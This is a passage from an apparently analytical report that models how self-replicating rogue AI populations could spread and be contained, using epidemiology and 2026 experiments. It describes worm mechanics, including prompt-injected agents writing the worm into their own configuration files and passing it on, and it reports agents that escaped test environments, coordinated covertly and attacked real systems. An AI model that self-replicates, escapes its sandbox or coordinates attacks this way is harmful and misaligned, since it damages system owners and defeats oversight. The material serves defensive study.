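Splitting a copy across devices also makes it fragile. If a TV box stays in the fleet for 20 days on average before its owner unplugs or replaces it, a copy that needs all 15 of its boxes will lose one after about 32 hours. A larger model takes at least 71 hours to set up a successor, so it would need spare boxes and a way to swap them in. Anthropic's test of 15 linked boxes did not involve any spreading.

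These limits may not last. Anthropic projects that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. Chris Canal, who runs the model-testing company EquiStamp, told Bonifacic that he would have expected real cause for worry around the summer of 2027. Both dates concern ability, and a small model as capable as GLM-5.2 would still run slowly on a TV box.

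### From hop time to speed

A hop is one complete replication, from the start of an attack to a running copy on the next machine. Palisade's hops took 30 to 60 minutes. Set-up alone on weak consumer devices takes days. If R is 2 and each generation lasts exactly one hop, ten generations turn one copy into 1,024:

| Time per hop | Type of host | Time to about 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | GPU server | 8 hours |
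| 40 hours | Consumer devices, smaller model | 17 days |
| 71 to 150 hours | Consumer devices, larger model | 30 to 63 days |

The replicator in the first row copies itself faster than most security teams respond. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. In that time, a 40-hour replicator goes through six generations and reaches 64 copies. A 50-minute replicator has time for 288 generations, but would run out of hosts long before then. So if AI worms do spread through household devices first, at the slower rate, defenders who respond at their present speed might still find a small population.

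The times in the table are minimums, because a generation also includes the search for a target and any failed attempts. Suppose each copy on a GPU server makes one attempt after another, each attempt takes 50 minutes whether or not it works, and one in three succeeds. If no copies are removed, the population grows by a third every 50 minutes and reaches 1,000 in about 20 hours instead of 8. Time spent searching would add to this, and nobody has measured it for GPU servers on the open internet. In every Palisade run, the agent had the target's address in advance. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable GPU servers is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

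The table's figures also hold only if the population grows. The Korea Times reports Anthropic's view that a worm on weak devices could keep growing if infected devices passed it on to enough others.

### Why a success rate is not a reproduction number

A success rate is the chance that one attempt works, whereas R is the average number of successful attempts a copy makes before it is removed. A copy needs about 1.2 attempts to replace itself if 81% succeed, three if a third succeed, and 17 if 6% succeed. Palisade's chain gave each copy a single target, so R could not exceed 1 no matter how capable the model was. A weaker model with 50 targets could spread faster than a stronger model with two.

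The 81% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 also applies only to the first generation. Its offspring run Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in 19% of its runs against the same server, so each needs about five targets to produce one new copy.

The Toronto runs allow a rough estimate of R. If the population grew steadily from one copy to about 21 in seven days, an average of 11 copies were running. They made about 64 attempts per run, or nine a day, which is 0.8 per copy per day. At a success rate of 32%, each copy started about 0.26 new copies a day. A copy would therefore have to survive roughly four days to replace itself. If defenders took the ten days that Air and colleagues cite, R would be about 2.6.

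That estimate holds only for a network in which every machine is vulnerable, a density Guan and colleagues call artificial. If one machine in ten were vulnerable, and the worm spent as long on each secure machine as on each vulnerable one, R would fall to about 0.26 and the outbreak would die out. The same worm could therefore be far above the threshold in one company's network and far below it in another's.

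Guan and colleagues describe growth that was linear at first and then slower. This is another reason for caution, because a population with a constant R above 1 should grow exponentially at the start. A network of 33 machines may be too small to show exponential growth. Copies also reserved their targets so that no two attacked the same machine, which leaves fewer targets for each copy as the number of copies rises.

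Real networks differ from the test networks in ways that affect all three factors. Palisade's servers had no web application firewall, limit on repeated attempts or intrusion detection. They also stored login details where a successful attacker would find them, which Air and colleagues say is rare in practice. On a more typical server, an attacker would need extra steps to get from the break-in to control of the machine. The Toronto network had no antivirus or active firewall, and every machine could reach every other. Dividing it into segments would have reduced the number of contacts, and monitoring would have shortened the time until removal. The worm contacted its other copies over unusual network ports and reused the same passwords across machines, both of which are patterns that monitoring software checks for.

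Other features of the tests may instead understate how readily a rogue AI could spread. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding and used an open-weight model from 2025. Air and colleagues did not train any model for the task. Copies of the Toronto worm returned to machines that had resisted earlier attempts and often got in eventually, so a low success rate per attempt did not protect a machine for long. The worm also gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines whose weaknesses became public only after its model's training, using advisories that the researchers supplied. Network defenses would lower R and a determined attacker could raise it, both by unknown factors, and no published experiment has yet tested the two together.

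### Agents taken over through messages

A worm can also spread by taking over agents that are already running. This requires only an agent that will act on what it reads, not a GPU server or a software flaw. Success rates for this kind of recruitment belong in a separate calculation, because the worm makes contact with new agents through conversation.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated such a worm on a private test network of OpenClaw agents. A message prompts an agent to write the worm's text into its own configuration file, which the agent reads whenever it starts. The text then instructs the agent to run a command and pass the worm on to other agents in shared chats. The worm can arrive in a direct message, a web page, or a skill package, which is an add-on that agents install from a public marketplace.

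In 2,250 trials, 63% of attacks completed all three stages: the worm's text stayed in the file, its command ran after a restart, and the agent passed the worm on. The rate ranged from 40% to 84% across the five language models tested. Attacks using skill packages succeeded most often, at 82%. No agent removed the infection by itself. In all 90 trials of a separate series, the text was still in place after five restarts.

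Zhang and colleagues report an R0 of 2.0 to 4.2, but this counts the new infections an infected agent causes in one "interaction cycle", not over its lifetime. They assumed that each agent meets five others per cycle and multiplied by the success rate, so 5 × 0.40 gives 2.0 and 5 × 0.84 gives 4.2. Their model also assumes that operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, so an infection lasts 20 cycles on average, which gives a lifetime R0 of 40 to 84. Their own ratio that includes recovery is lower, at 21 to 32, because they first convert both rates to continuous ones.

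With so little clean-up, a worm in this model would persist even if it produced only 0.06 new infections per cycle, so a per-cycle figure below 1 does not mean the worm would die out. A figure above 1 does not guarantee an outbreak either, although the paper treats it as if it did. The worm would die out if operators cleaned more than two thirds of infected agents each cycle when the agents run the most resistant language model, or more than 81% when they run the most compliant one.

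Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent clean-up alone cannot prevent a large outbreak, but they modelled only two clean-up rates. At the higher rate of 50%, between 37% and 58% of agents stay infected. Whether operators could exceed that rate depends on how long a cycle lasts. A cycle in the model has no fixed length in hours, so the projected seven or eight cycles to near saturation also cannot be converted into days.

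The lifetime figures are also too high if an agent keeps meeting the same peers. An agent with five fixed contacts can infect at most five others until some of them recover and can be infected again. The five contacts are an assumption, and only the success rates come from the trials. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, because real channels carry other traffic and people may notice a strange request to change a configuration file.

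The worm also weakened in their relay tests when agents passed it on in their own words. Its instructions became vaguer and less authoritative with each retelling, and chains lasted an average of three hops out of a possible five. Chains averaged 4.8 hops when the worm spread through skill packages, which carry the text unchanged. It is therefore reasonable to assume a constant success rate for packages, but not for direct messages.

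In the defence tests, written warnings in an agent's instructions reduced the worm's overall success rate from 65% to 37% at best, an E of about 0.43 in the terms used for patches. Restricting the commands an agent could run stopped the harmful command, but the worm still spread in 70% of trials, so infected agents became carriers without symptoms. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose changes disappear when the session ends, reduced success to zero because the worm could no longer write itself into the configuration file.

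OpenClaw already includes the sandbox as an option. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable configuration files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and none had the sandbox switched on. Only 14 of the files they collected came from active deployments, so the true share of protected agents could well be above zero. That share and the number of peers each agent meets could also vary widely between communities of agents, but the projection treats all 40,000 agents as alike in both respects.

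## Unequal spread and minimum population sizes

The reproduction number R is an average, so two populations with the same R can fare very differently. An outbreak can die out by chance even when R is above 1. A few well-connected hosts can keep an outbreak going when the typical host is too isolated to sustain it. If copies of an AI cooperate, R also changes with the number of copies.

### Extinction by chance

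Most outbreaks start with very few copies, and all of them may fail before the average has time to matter. A branching process gives the probability of this if copies reproduce independently. Let x be the probability that the line descending from one copy eventually dies out. If the copy starts n others, its line dies out only if all n of their lines do, which has probability xⁿ. Averaging over the possible values of n gives

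x = p₀ + p₁x + p₂x² + p₃x³ + …

where pₙ is the probability that a copy starts exactly n others. The value x = 1 always solves this equation. If R is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, and that is the extinction probability.

If all copies have the same prospects and succeed at random moments, n follows a Poisson distribution and the equation becomes x = e^(−R(1 − x)). For R = 1.5, the solution is about 0.42. Putting x = 0 into the right-hand side, and then putting each result back in, gives the chances that the line has died out by the first, second and third generations, which are 0.22, 0.31 and 0.36. More than half of the lines that die out therefore do so at the first step, when the original copy starts no others.

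Copies rarely have equal chances of spreading. One may land on a machine with nothing vulnerable nearby, and another on an administrator's machine with passwords for a whole company. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005) warned in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* that R0 can obscure large differences of this kind. In the 2003 SARS epidemic, some patients infected unusually many others. Epidemiologists usually describe this variation with a negative binomial distribution, whose dispersion parameter k is small when a few cases cause most of the spread. The extinction probability x then satisfies x = (1 + R(1 − x)/k)^(−k).

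A k of 0.16 is towards the low end of estimates for SARS and COVID-19. With R at 1.5 in both columns, it changes the outlook considerably:

| | Equal prospects (Poisson) | A few copies do most of the spreading (k = 0.16) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that start no others | 22% | 69% |
| Chance that one copy's line dies out | 42% | 90% |
| Chance that 20 separate introductions all die out | 1 in 40 million | 12% |
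| Average number of copies in the tenth generation, if the line survives | 100 | 570 |

Uneven spread protects defenders against a single escape but not against a long series of them. With a k of 0.16, one introduction in ten takes off on average, so an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. The surviving line is also larger at each stage, because it probably includes an early copy that started many others. The 88% figure assumes that introductions fail independently. Twenty copies that depend on one stolen cloud account could all stop on the same day, so the chance that all 20 fail would be higher than 12%.

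A run of failed outbreaks is therefore weak evidence that R is below 1. At an R of 1.5 and a k of 0.16, ten introductions would all fail about a third of the time. Nobody knows of a self-sustaining rogue AI population as of late 2026, but after only a handful of real escapes, the absence of one would be unsurprising even if R were above 1.

Responders could also make the opposite mistake and take a chain that will die out for the beginning of sustained growth. According to *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions*, large outbreaks can occur even when R0 is below 1 if transmission varies between individuals. At an R of 0.9, a chain started by one copy averages ten copies in total, whatever the value of k. The standard deviation of that total is about 30 if every copy has the same expected number of offspring, and 77 if k is 0.16, so a chain could reach 100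 copies and still die out.

### Superspreading among AI assistants

One experiment has measured k for a replicator that spreads between AI agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulated groups of personal assistants, each with its own user and private memory, that cannot contact one another directly. A hostile text spreads when an assistant reads it in a shared file, stores it in memory and includes it in a file that another user's assistant later reads. Like the OpenClaw worm, the text infects agents that are already running.

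In the largest tests, the researchers placed three infected files among 30 assistants and ran the group for up to 60 time steps. They ran three such groups with each of four language models, for 12 runs in total. Of the 318 assistants that became infected, 53% infected nobody, and the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions. Some of the 53% caught the infection too late to pass it on, but even among assistants infected by step 30, about 20 steps before the runs ended, 43% infected nobody.

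| Model | R for assistants infected by step 15 | R for steps 16–30 | k | Chance that one line dies out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | over 1,000 | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 71% |

The last column applies the extinction equation to each model's early R and k. A line of infected Kimi assistants is more likely to die out than a line of infected Luna assistants, even though Kimi has the highest R and Luna the lowest. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put k for COVID-19 at about 0.1, with roughly 10% of cases causing 80% of transmission. Later estimates ranged from 0.01 to 0.72, according to a review cited in *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies*.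 The k values for Kimi and DeepSeek are within that range.

The figures for each model rest on three runs and only 19 to 30 early infections. One Kimi assistant infected 19 others, and without it the early R for Kimi would be about 1.4 instead of 2.1. The estimated extinction chances are probably too high. If they were right, and the three infected files in each run started independent lines, there would be only about a 2% chance of all 12 runs taking off, as they did. The fitted k includes assistants that had little time left to infect anyone, which makes spread look more uneven than it was. Infected files also stayed in circulation, so a line could restart after stopping, which can't happen in a branching process. One line paused for 23 steps and then infected five more assistants.

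The cause of uneven spread affects what defenders can do about it. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* distinguishes people who spread a disease because they have many contacts from people who are biologically more infectious. People with many contacts also tend to catch the disease early, so an epidemic may run out of them to infect, while the more infectious people may keep driving it throughout. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz note that superspreaders in the SARS epidemic had no obvious features that would have identified them in advance.

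Among the AI assistants, contacts seem to matter more. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run, and a company could identify such assistants from its file logs before any outbreak. But contacts can't be the whole explanation. Luna assistants ran in the same three groups with the same schedule of tasks, yet none infected more than three others. They copied the text into their new files about half as often as assistants running GPT-OSS or DeepSeek.

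### Hubs

Epidemiologists and physicists call a host with far more connections than most a hub. Hubs raise R by more than their share of the population suggests, because they are both more likely to catch an infection and able to pass it to more others. A host's number of links therefore counts twice. With β again the rate of infection per link and d the removal rate, a network wired at random has

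R0 = (β/d) × (average of the squared number of links) / (average number of links)

Suppose that 990 of 1,000 machines have four links each and the other ten have 104. The average number of links is five, but the average of the squared numbers is 124. If β/d is 0.1, a calculation using only the average number of links gives an R0 of 0.5 and predicts extinction, while the full formula gives about 2.5. Defenders would have to protect about 600 machines at random to bring R below 1. If they instead protected the ten machines with 104 links, no remaining machine would have more than four links, and R would be at most 0.4.

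Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani worked out the extreme case of this in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001). In a scale-free network, the share of hosts with n links falls as n^(−γ), and for the internet γ is about 2.5. For any γ between 2 and 3, the average of n² grows without limit as the network gets larger. The threshold for β/d then falls toward zero, so in a large enough network any infection can persist, however poorly it spreads.

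Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani wanted to explain why computer viruses survived for so long while infecting only a tiny fraction of computers. In data on 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000, strains of some types typically lasted 14 months and others 6 to 9 months, although anti-virus software appeared within days or weeks of the first report. In the standard model, such long survival at such low prevalence would require every virus to be barely above the threshold. In the scale-free model it is normal, because a weak infection survives around the hubs and rarely reaches other computers. At a β/d of 0.05 and an average of six links per host, their formula gives an infected share of about 0.25%. The explanation fits the data well, but they inferred the shape of the network from the viruses' behavior and did not map the contacts through which the viruses spread.

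The threshold is zero only in an infinite network. A finite network has a largest hub, which keeps the threshold above zero. In the same model with an average of six links per host, the threshold for β/d is about 0.048 for a million hosts and 0.032 for a billion. If every host had exactly six links, it would be 0.167. Calculations that ignore hubs can overestimate the threshold by a factor of ten or more, according to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014).

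Some changes to the other assumptions make little difference. *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* gives the same threshold for infections that leave hosts immune. *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* proves that the threshold still vanishes if hubs tend to link to other hubs or to avoid them. The shape of the network matters more. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* notes that epidemics behave as they do in a uniform network when γ is above 4. The threshold may also survive at any network size if hosts form tight clusters, according to work reviewed in *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology*. Company networks divided into segments may be closer to that case.

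Simulations in Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Immunization of complex networks* also showed the advantage of protecting hubs. With β/d set to 0.25, random protection eliminated the infection in a fairly uniform network once about 38% of hosts were immune. In a scale-free network, protecting the most connected 16% was enough. Random protection would in theory have to cover every host in an infinite scale-free network, but their formula gives about 81% for a network of a million hosts.

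*Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity* reports that protecting hubs helps far less when they can't infect more hosts in a given time than other hosts can. An AI copy that attacks servers one after another is limited by its own speed, so a host with 10,000 reachable targets may be no more dangerous than one with 100. A widely shared file doesn't have this limit because its readers open it themselves. One file in the assistant experiment infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps. Large cloud and model providers may be similar hubs for AI copies that rent their resources.

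Defenders without a map of the network can find hubs by picking machines at random and protecting one random neighbour of each. In the example with 1,000 machines, a randomly picked machine is a hub 1% of the time, but following a random link leads to a hub about 21% of the time.

### Cooperation and the critical population size

The discussion so far has assumed that each copy succeeds or fails on its own. Crawley and Tanaka also model copies that cooperate, and find that such a population may need a minimum size to grow. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

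In this version of the model, all N copies work together on one attempt per interval, for example to break into a cloud platform. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N). Success adds κ new copies for each existing one, and μ is again the fraction of copies lost per interval. With time measured in intervals,

dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The population grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ, the ratio of losses to gains. R is now κp(N)/μ, so it rises with N if larger groups succeed more often.

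To find p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through possible sequences of actions. Searching one step deeper multiplies the work by a constant factor, because every path branches. They assume that each increase in depth solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved. They also assume that the useful work grows in proportion to N, since copies can explore different branches and share what they find. Together these assumptions give

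1 − p(N) = (1 − a) × (N/N₀)^(−c)

where a is the success rate in a test with N₀ copies. The exponent c, which they call the collaboration gain, determines how quickly failures become rarer as the population grows. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − a)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/c)

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%. The ratio of losses to gains is 0.20, so growth requires a success rate of 20%, and a group of 16 would shrink. With a c of 0.035, each doubling of the population reduces the failure rate by only about 2.4%, but the success rate reaches 20% after nearly five doublings. The critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. R rises from about 0.04 for a single copy to 0.5 for 16 copies and 1.1 for 1,000, even though no individual copy becomes more capable.

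The critical size is very sensitive to the ratio of losses to gains:

| Losses divided by gains (μ/κ) | Critical size |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 82 |
| 0.20 | 463 |
| 0.25 | 2,900 |
| 0.30 | 21,000 |
| 0.40 | 1.7 million |

If defenders remove copies one and a half times as fast, or reduce the gains from each success by a third, the ratio rises from 0.20 to 0.30 and the critical size increases by a factor of 45. The increase is this large because cooperation helps so little that reaching even a slightly higher required success rate takes many more doublings in size.

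In this model, removing part of a population can also make the rest decline. If R is constant and above 1, removing copies only delays growth, and a population that grows by about 20% a day recovers from a 90% loss in less than two weeks. By contrast, 1,000 cooperating copies with a κ of 1 and a μ of 0.20 grow by about 2% per interval. If defenders remove 900, the remaining 100 are too few to sustain themselves and shrink by about 4% per interval, even if the defenders only maintain the old removal rate.

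A temporary effort can have the same result. If defenders raise μ to 0.30, the population of 1,000 falls below the critical size of 463 in about nine intervals, and it keeps declining after they return to the old removal rate. The Michelangelo clean-up could not cause a lasting decline in this way, because the viruses did not cooperate with one another. But the decline is slow near the critical size. A population reduced to 420 would need about 75 intervals to halve, and a few dozen new copies from elsewhere could start it growing again.

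In the model, defenders can also shrink the population by keeping copies apart, without removing any. If they split 1,000 cooperating copies into ten groups that couldn't communicate, each group would be below the critical size and all ten would shrink. If two groups of 300 found each other, the combined group would begin to grow. A lone escaped copy would almost certainly fail, but agents that escape together might already be numerous enough to grow. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were coordinating before they reached any outside system.

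### Tests of the cooperation model

The threshold depends on the assumption that a success benefits every copy. This is reasonable if the population discovers a flaw that all copies can exploit in parallel. But if a success yields a fixed gain, such as one stolen account that pays for 50 servers, each copy's share shrinks as the population grows. Beyond the first few copies, a larger population would then have a lower R, and there would be no critical size above which growth became self-sustaining.

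Cooperation may also become less efficient in large groups. Crawley and Tanaka tried several alternatives, keeping the other numbers in their example unchanged. If useful work grows only as N^0.72, the critical size rises from 463 to about 1,700. If a shared bottleneck limits total useful work, the critical size is about 550, but every population shrinks if the collaboration gain is below about 0.026. If crowding reduces the work that large groups can do, only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow. This last case assumes that surplus copies can't stay idle or work separately, but capable agents probably could.

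The loss fraction μ may not stay constant as the population grows. A larger population may be easier to detect, which would raise μ and slow growth. But if it overwhelms the responders, μ falls, which reinforces the effect of cooperation. The equations also leave out chance, so a population slightly above the critical size could still die out after a few unlucky intervals.

No one has directly measured p(N) for agents trying to add more agents. As a consistency check, Crawley and Tanaka used OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 GPT-5.6 Sol agents on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of whether agents can produce a working exploit for a known software flaw. The success rates fit their formula with values of c between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. Each fit uses only three data points, and Crawley and Tanaka warn that many other curves would fit them too.

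That range leaves the critical size almost unknown. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, the critical size falls from about 1,800 at the lowest value of c to 88 at the highest. If losses are 30% of gains, it falls from about 370,000 to 610. They therefore propose that laboratories measure success rates in controlled environments while gradually increasing the number of agents, and repeat the measurements for each new model. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

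## Surveillance and containment

Removing copies faster lowers R whether or not the copies cooperate, but defenders can only remove copies they have found. Surveillance and containment, a public health strategy built around that limit, means finding each case quickly and stopping spread around it instead of protecting everyone. Its best-known success was against smallpox, which still caused an estimated 50 million cases a year in the 1950s, according to *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia's Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977*.

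### From mass vaccination to finding cases

The World Health Organization (WHO) first tried to eradicate smallpox by vaccinating at least 80% of the people in every country. This eliminated the disease in some countries but not others, and in 1964 a WHO committee raised the target to 100%. In Central Java, a 1969 survey found a vaccination rate above 95% among 23 million people, but the province still recorded over 1,700 cases that year. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* reports that nearly all of these cases were among people whom vaccinators had missed. Vaccinators who wanted high totals often revaccinated accessible groups such as schoolchildren, while many other people never received a dose. Software patching tends to have the same weakness, because well-run companies install every update while neglected machines remain vulnerable.

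The alternative to mass vaccination grew out of a supply shortage. In December 1966 William Foege of the CDC, the US public health agency, was in eastern Nigeria waiting for supplies for a mass campaign when a missionary reported smallpox in a village. According to *Western and Central Africa*, a chapter of the WHO's history of the programme, Foege's team borrowed transport and vaccinated people in the village and along nearby roads, and the outbreak ended within four weeks, after 19 cases. Missionaries with a radio network helped the team find two more outbreaks, of 14 and 5 cases, which ended within three weeks. The team then collected weekly reports from clinics across the region and concentrated on the places where cases appeared. By the end of June 1967 transmission seemed to have stopped, although the team had vaccinated only 750,000 of the region's 12 million people, or about 6%.

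Vaccinating contacts was only part of this. The team also ran mass campaigns in the city of Abakaliki and around Enugu, the last place with continuing spread, and most of the region had probably never sustained the disease without new cases from the north. But mass vaccination alone did not protect Abakaliki, which had an outbreak of 33 cases shortly after a campaign had effectively vaccinated 88% of its people (Lane, 2006, *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*).

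In mid-1968 most of the West and Central African countries in the programme agreed to give priority to finding and containing outbreaks. Routine reports in Nigeria had covered only about 5% of cases. CDC teams now went to markets and schools, showed people pictures of smallpox patients and asked whether they had seen anyone similar. Across nine countries, the share of known cases found by active searching rose from 5% in the first half of 1968 to 67% in October. The number of known cases rose from 197 in August to 289 in September, then fell steadily. Teams found the region's last known case in May 1970. A new search for rogue AI copies would probably produce a similar early rise in known copies, which officials could mistake for failure.

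Teams also gave 33 million vaccinations in 1969 and 22 million in 1970, so we can't attribute the whole decline to containment. The evidence for containment is better in places where vaccination coverage was still low when smallpox disappeared. According to Lane, Mali eliminated the disease with barely 51% of its people vaccinated, and seven of Sierra Leone's 13 districts were free of it before mass vaccination was due to begin.

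The WHO then urged Asian countries to adopt the strategy. At one time, 150,000 field workers were searching from village to village in the Indian subcontinent, according to *Smallpox* (Breman, 2021). When they confirmed a case, the programme hired a guard to keep the patient at home around the clock, and it vaccinated residents of villages within 5 km. The World Health Assembly certified eradication in 1980.

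### Why smallpox was easy to contain

The West African programme also vaccinated children against measles, with much less lasting results. In cities, a campaign reduced measles cases by about half for one year. One measles case often led to six or more others, many of them caught in markets or schools, and investigators could seldom work out who had infected whom. Smallpox patients rarely infected more than three others, most of whom lived in the same household.

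Other features of smallpox helped. Ordinary people could recognise the rash, and Breman lists no asymptomatic carriers. Patients spread little virus before the rash appeared, and by then many were too ill to travel. Symptoms appeared about two weeks after infection, which gave teams time to reach contacts. Vaccination within about three days of exposure could still prevent the disease. Smallpox could spread poorly even where no mass vaccination campaign was under way. Mack studied 47 importations into Europe between 1950 and 1971 and found that 13 caused no further cases.

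An AI copy need not share these features of smallpox. It has no rash to reveal it, it can start other copies before anyone notices it, and a generation can last less than an hour. How useful the smallpox example is therefore depends on which of these features containment requires.

### The hidden share

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, found that two numbers largely decide whether isolating patients can stop an outbreak. One is R0. The other is the share of transmission that occurs before symptoms, or from people who never develop any. Call this hidden share h, and let e be the efficacy of isolation, meaning the share of later transmission that it prevents. Then

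R = R0[h + (1 − h)(1 − e)]

Isolation comes too late to affect the hidden share h. Of the remaining 1 − h, a fraction 1 − e still gets through. R is below 1 if

h < 1 − (1 − 1/R0)/e

With an R0 of 3 and an e of 0.9, h must stay below about 26%. If isolation is only 75% effective, the limit falls to 11%. With an R0 of 5 and the same 75%, the condition cannot be met even if h is zero. The condition has the same form as the one for imperfect patches, with the visible share of transmission, 1 − h, replacing the share of hosts patched.

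Fraser and colleagues estimated R0 and h for four diseases. The last column shows the highest R0, calculated with their formula, at which 90% effective isolation alone would contain an outbreak.

| Disease | R0 | Hidden share | Highest R0 that isolation could control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | under 11% | at least 5 |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | 3.6–10 |
| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30–50% | 1.8–2.7 |
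| HIV | up to about 5 | over 80% | at most 1.2 |

Isolating patients can readily control SARS, but smallpox may require contact tracing as well. Influenza is very hard to control with these measures, because much of its transmission happens before symptoms appear and the time between successive infections is short. HIV spreads less readily than smallpox, but people pass it on for years without symptoms, so isolating AIDS patients would have done little to stop the early epidemic.

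In field reports, smallpox patients rarely infected more than three others, fewer than the R0 estimate of 4 to 10 would suggest. This is probably because R0 describes a population without immunity, whereas many people around the observed patients had already had the disease or the vaccine.

Fraser and colleagues considered the best case, in which patients are isolated as soon as symptoms appear. Any delay increases h. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* describes a COVID-19 model that includes delays. In that model, when R0 was above 2.5, isolation and contact tracing succeeded only if less than 1% of transmission occurred before symptoms.

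For AI copies, h is the share of new copies that a copy starts before defenders detect and isolate it. Suppose each copy starts 0.3 others a day and, if not isolated, runs for ten days on average with a constant risk of stopping, so R0 is 3. If defenders find every copy three days after it starts, h is 26%, the highest value at which 90% effective isolation can stop the population from growing. If they need ten days, the median that Air and colleagues cite for companies to detect an intrusion, h rises to 63% and R is about 2. The population would then double every generation, even though defenders isolated nine tenths of the copies that reached day ten.

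A response also raises the hidden share that investigators observe, because better control of visible cases leaves hidden transmission as a larger part of what remains (*Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases*). In the three-day example, hidden transmission makes up 26% of the total before the response and 78% afterwards. A team that put 78% into the formula would calculate an R of 2.4 and might give up on a response that had already brought R down to 1. The team needs the share from before the response, or an estimate corrected for the response's effect.

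### Symptoms of a rogue copy

For a copy, a symptom is any trace that somebody could notice and tell apart from normal activity. Different kinds of replicator leave different traces:

| Signal | Who could see it | What it can reveal | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained GPU use | Server owner, cloud company | Weight replicators, and GPU machines that serve other copies | A forgotten or unannounced job |
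| Transfers of tens or hundreds of gigabytes | Network operator | Weight replicators while they spread | Backups, ordinary model downloads |
| Repeated calls to a model provider | Provider, hosting company | API-dependent replicators | Most AI applications |
| Payments for new servers | Compute seller, bank | Copies that rent their hosts | Any growing business |
| Abuse reports | Victims, internet providers | Copies that attack or defraud people | Crime by humans |

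No single signal can detect every kind of self-replicating AI. A replicator that runs on a model provider's API uses hardly any computing power on its host, so a search for busy GPUs would miss it. The small devices in the Toronto worm query a captured GPU machine rather than a provider's API, so a model provider would not see them. Network monitoring inside the affected company could reveal both these queries and the load on the GPU.

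The timing of a signal matters as much as its coverage. In SARS, symptoms could appear before patients became infectious. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* suggests that this is why SARS was far easier to control than COVID-19, which patients could transmit before they had symptoms. Weight replicators resemble SARS in this respect, because the weights must finish transferring before the new copy can run. Automatically blocking the transfer, which takes minutes or hours, would prevent the new copy from starting. A payment for a new server is also an early sign.

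An API-dependent replicator gives no such warning, since its instruction files look like any other small files. The provider cannot notice a new copy until the copy sends a request. Abuse reports usually come later, after the copy has attacked someone and perhaps spread. These comparisons assume that copies do not try to look normal, so they describe the easiest case for defenders.

### How long detection took in 2026

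The known incidents of 2026 provide evidence about how long unauthorised activity by AI agents can go unnoticed, although none involved a self-sustaining population.

The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face in July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated it for six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they reported that agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack, which lasted several days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages there, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had started the agents for its tests, so the attack grew by recruiting existing agents rather than by replication.

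Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the outside investigation to 7–13 July. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed, or did not act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

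Hugging Face reacted before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on the company's public products would have identified the activity as unsafe, but the agents were running with reduced safeguards.

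Anthropic took longer to notice its own incidents. Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. The earliest break-in happened in April, but Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July, after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review more than 141,000 test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that the two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. Each run involved a single Claude instance, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents.

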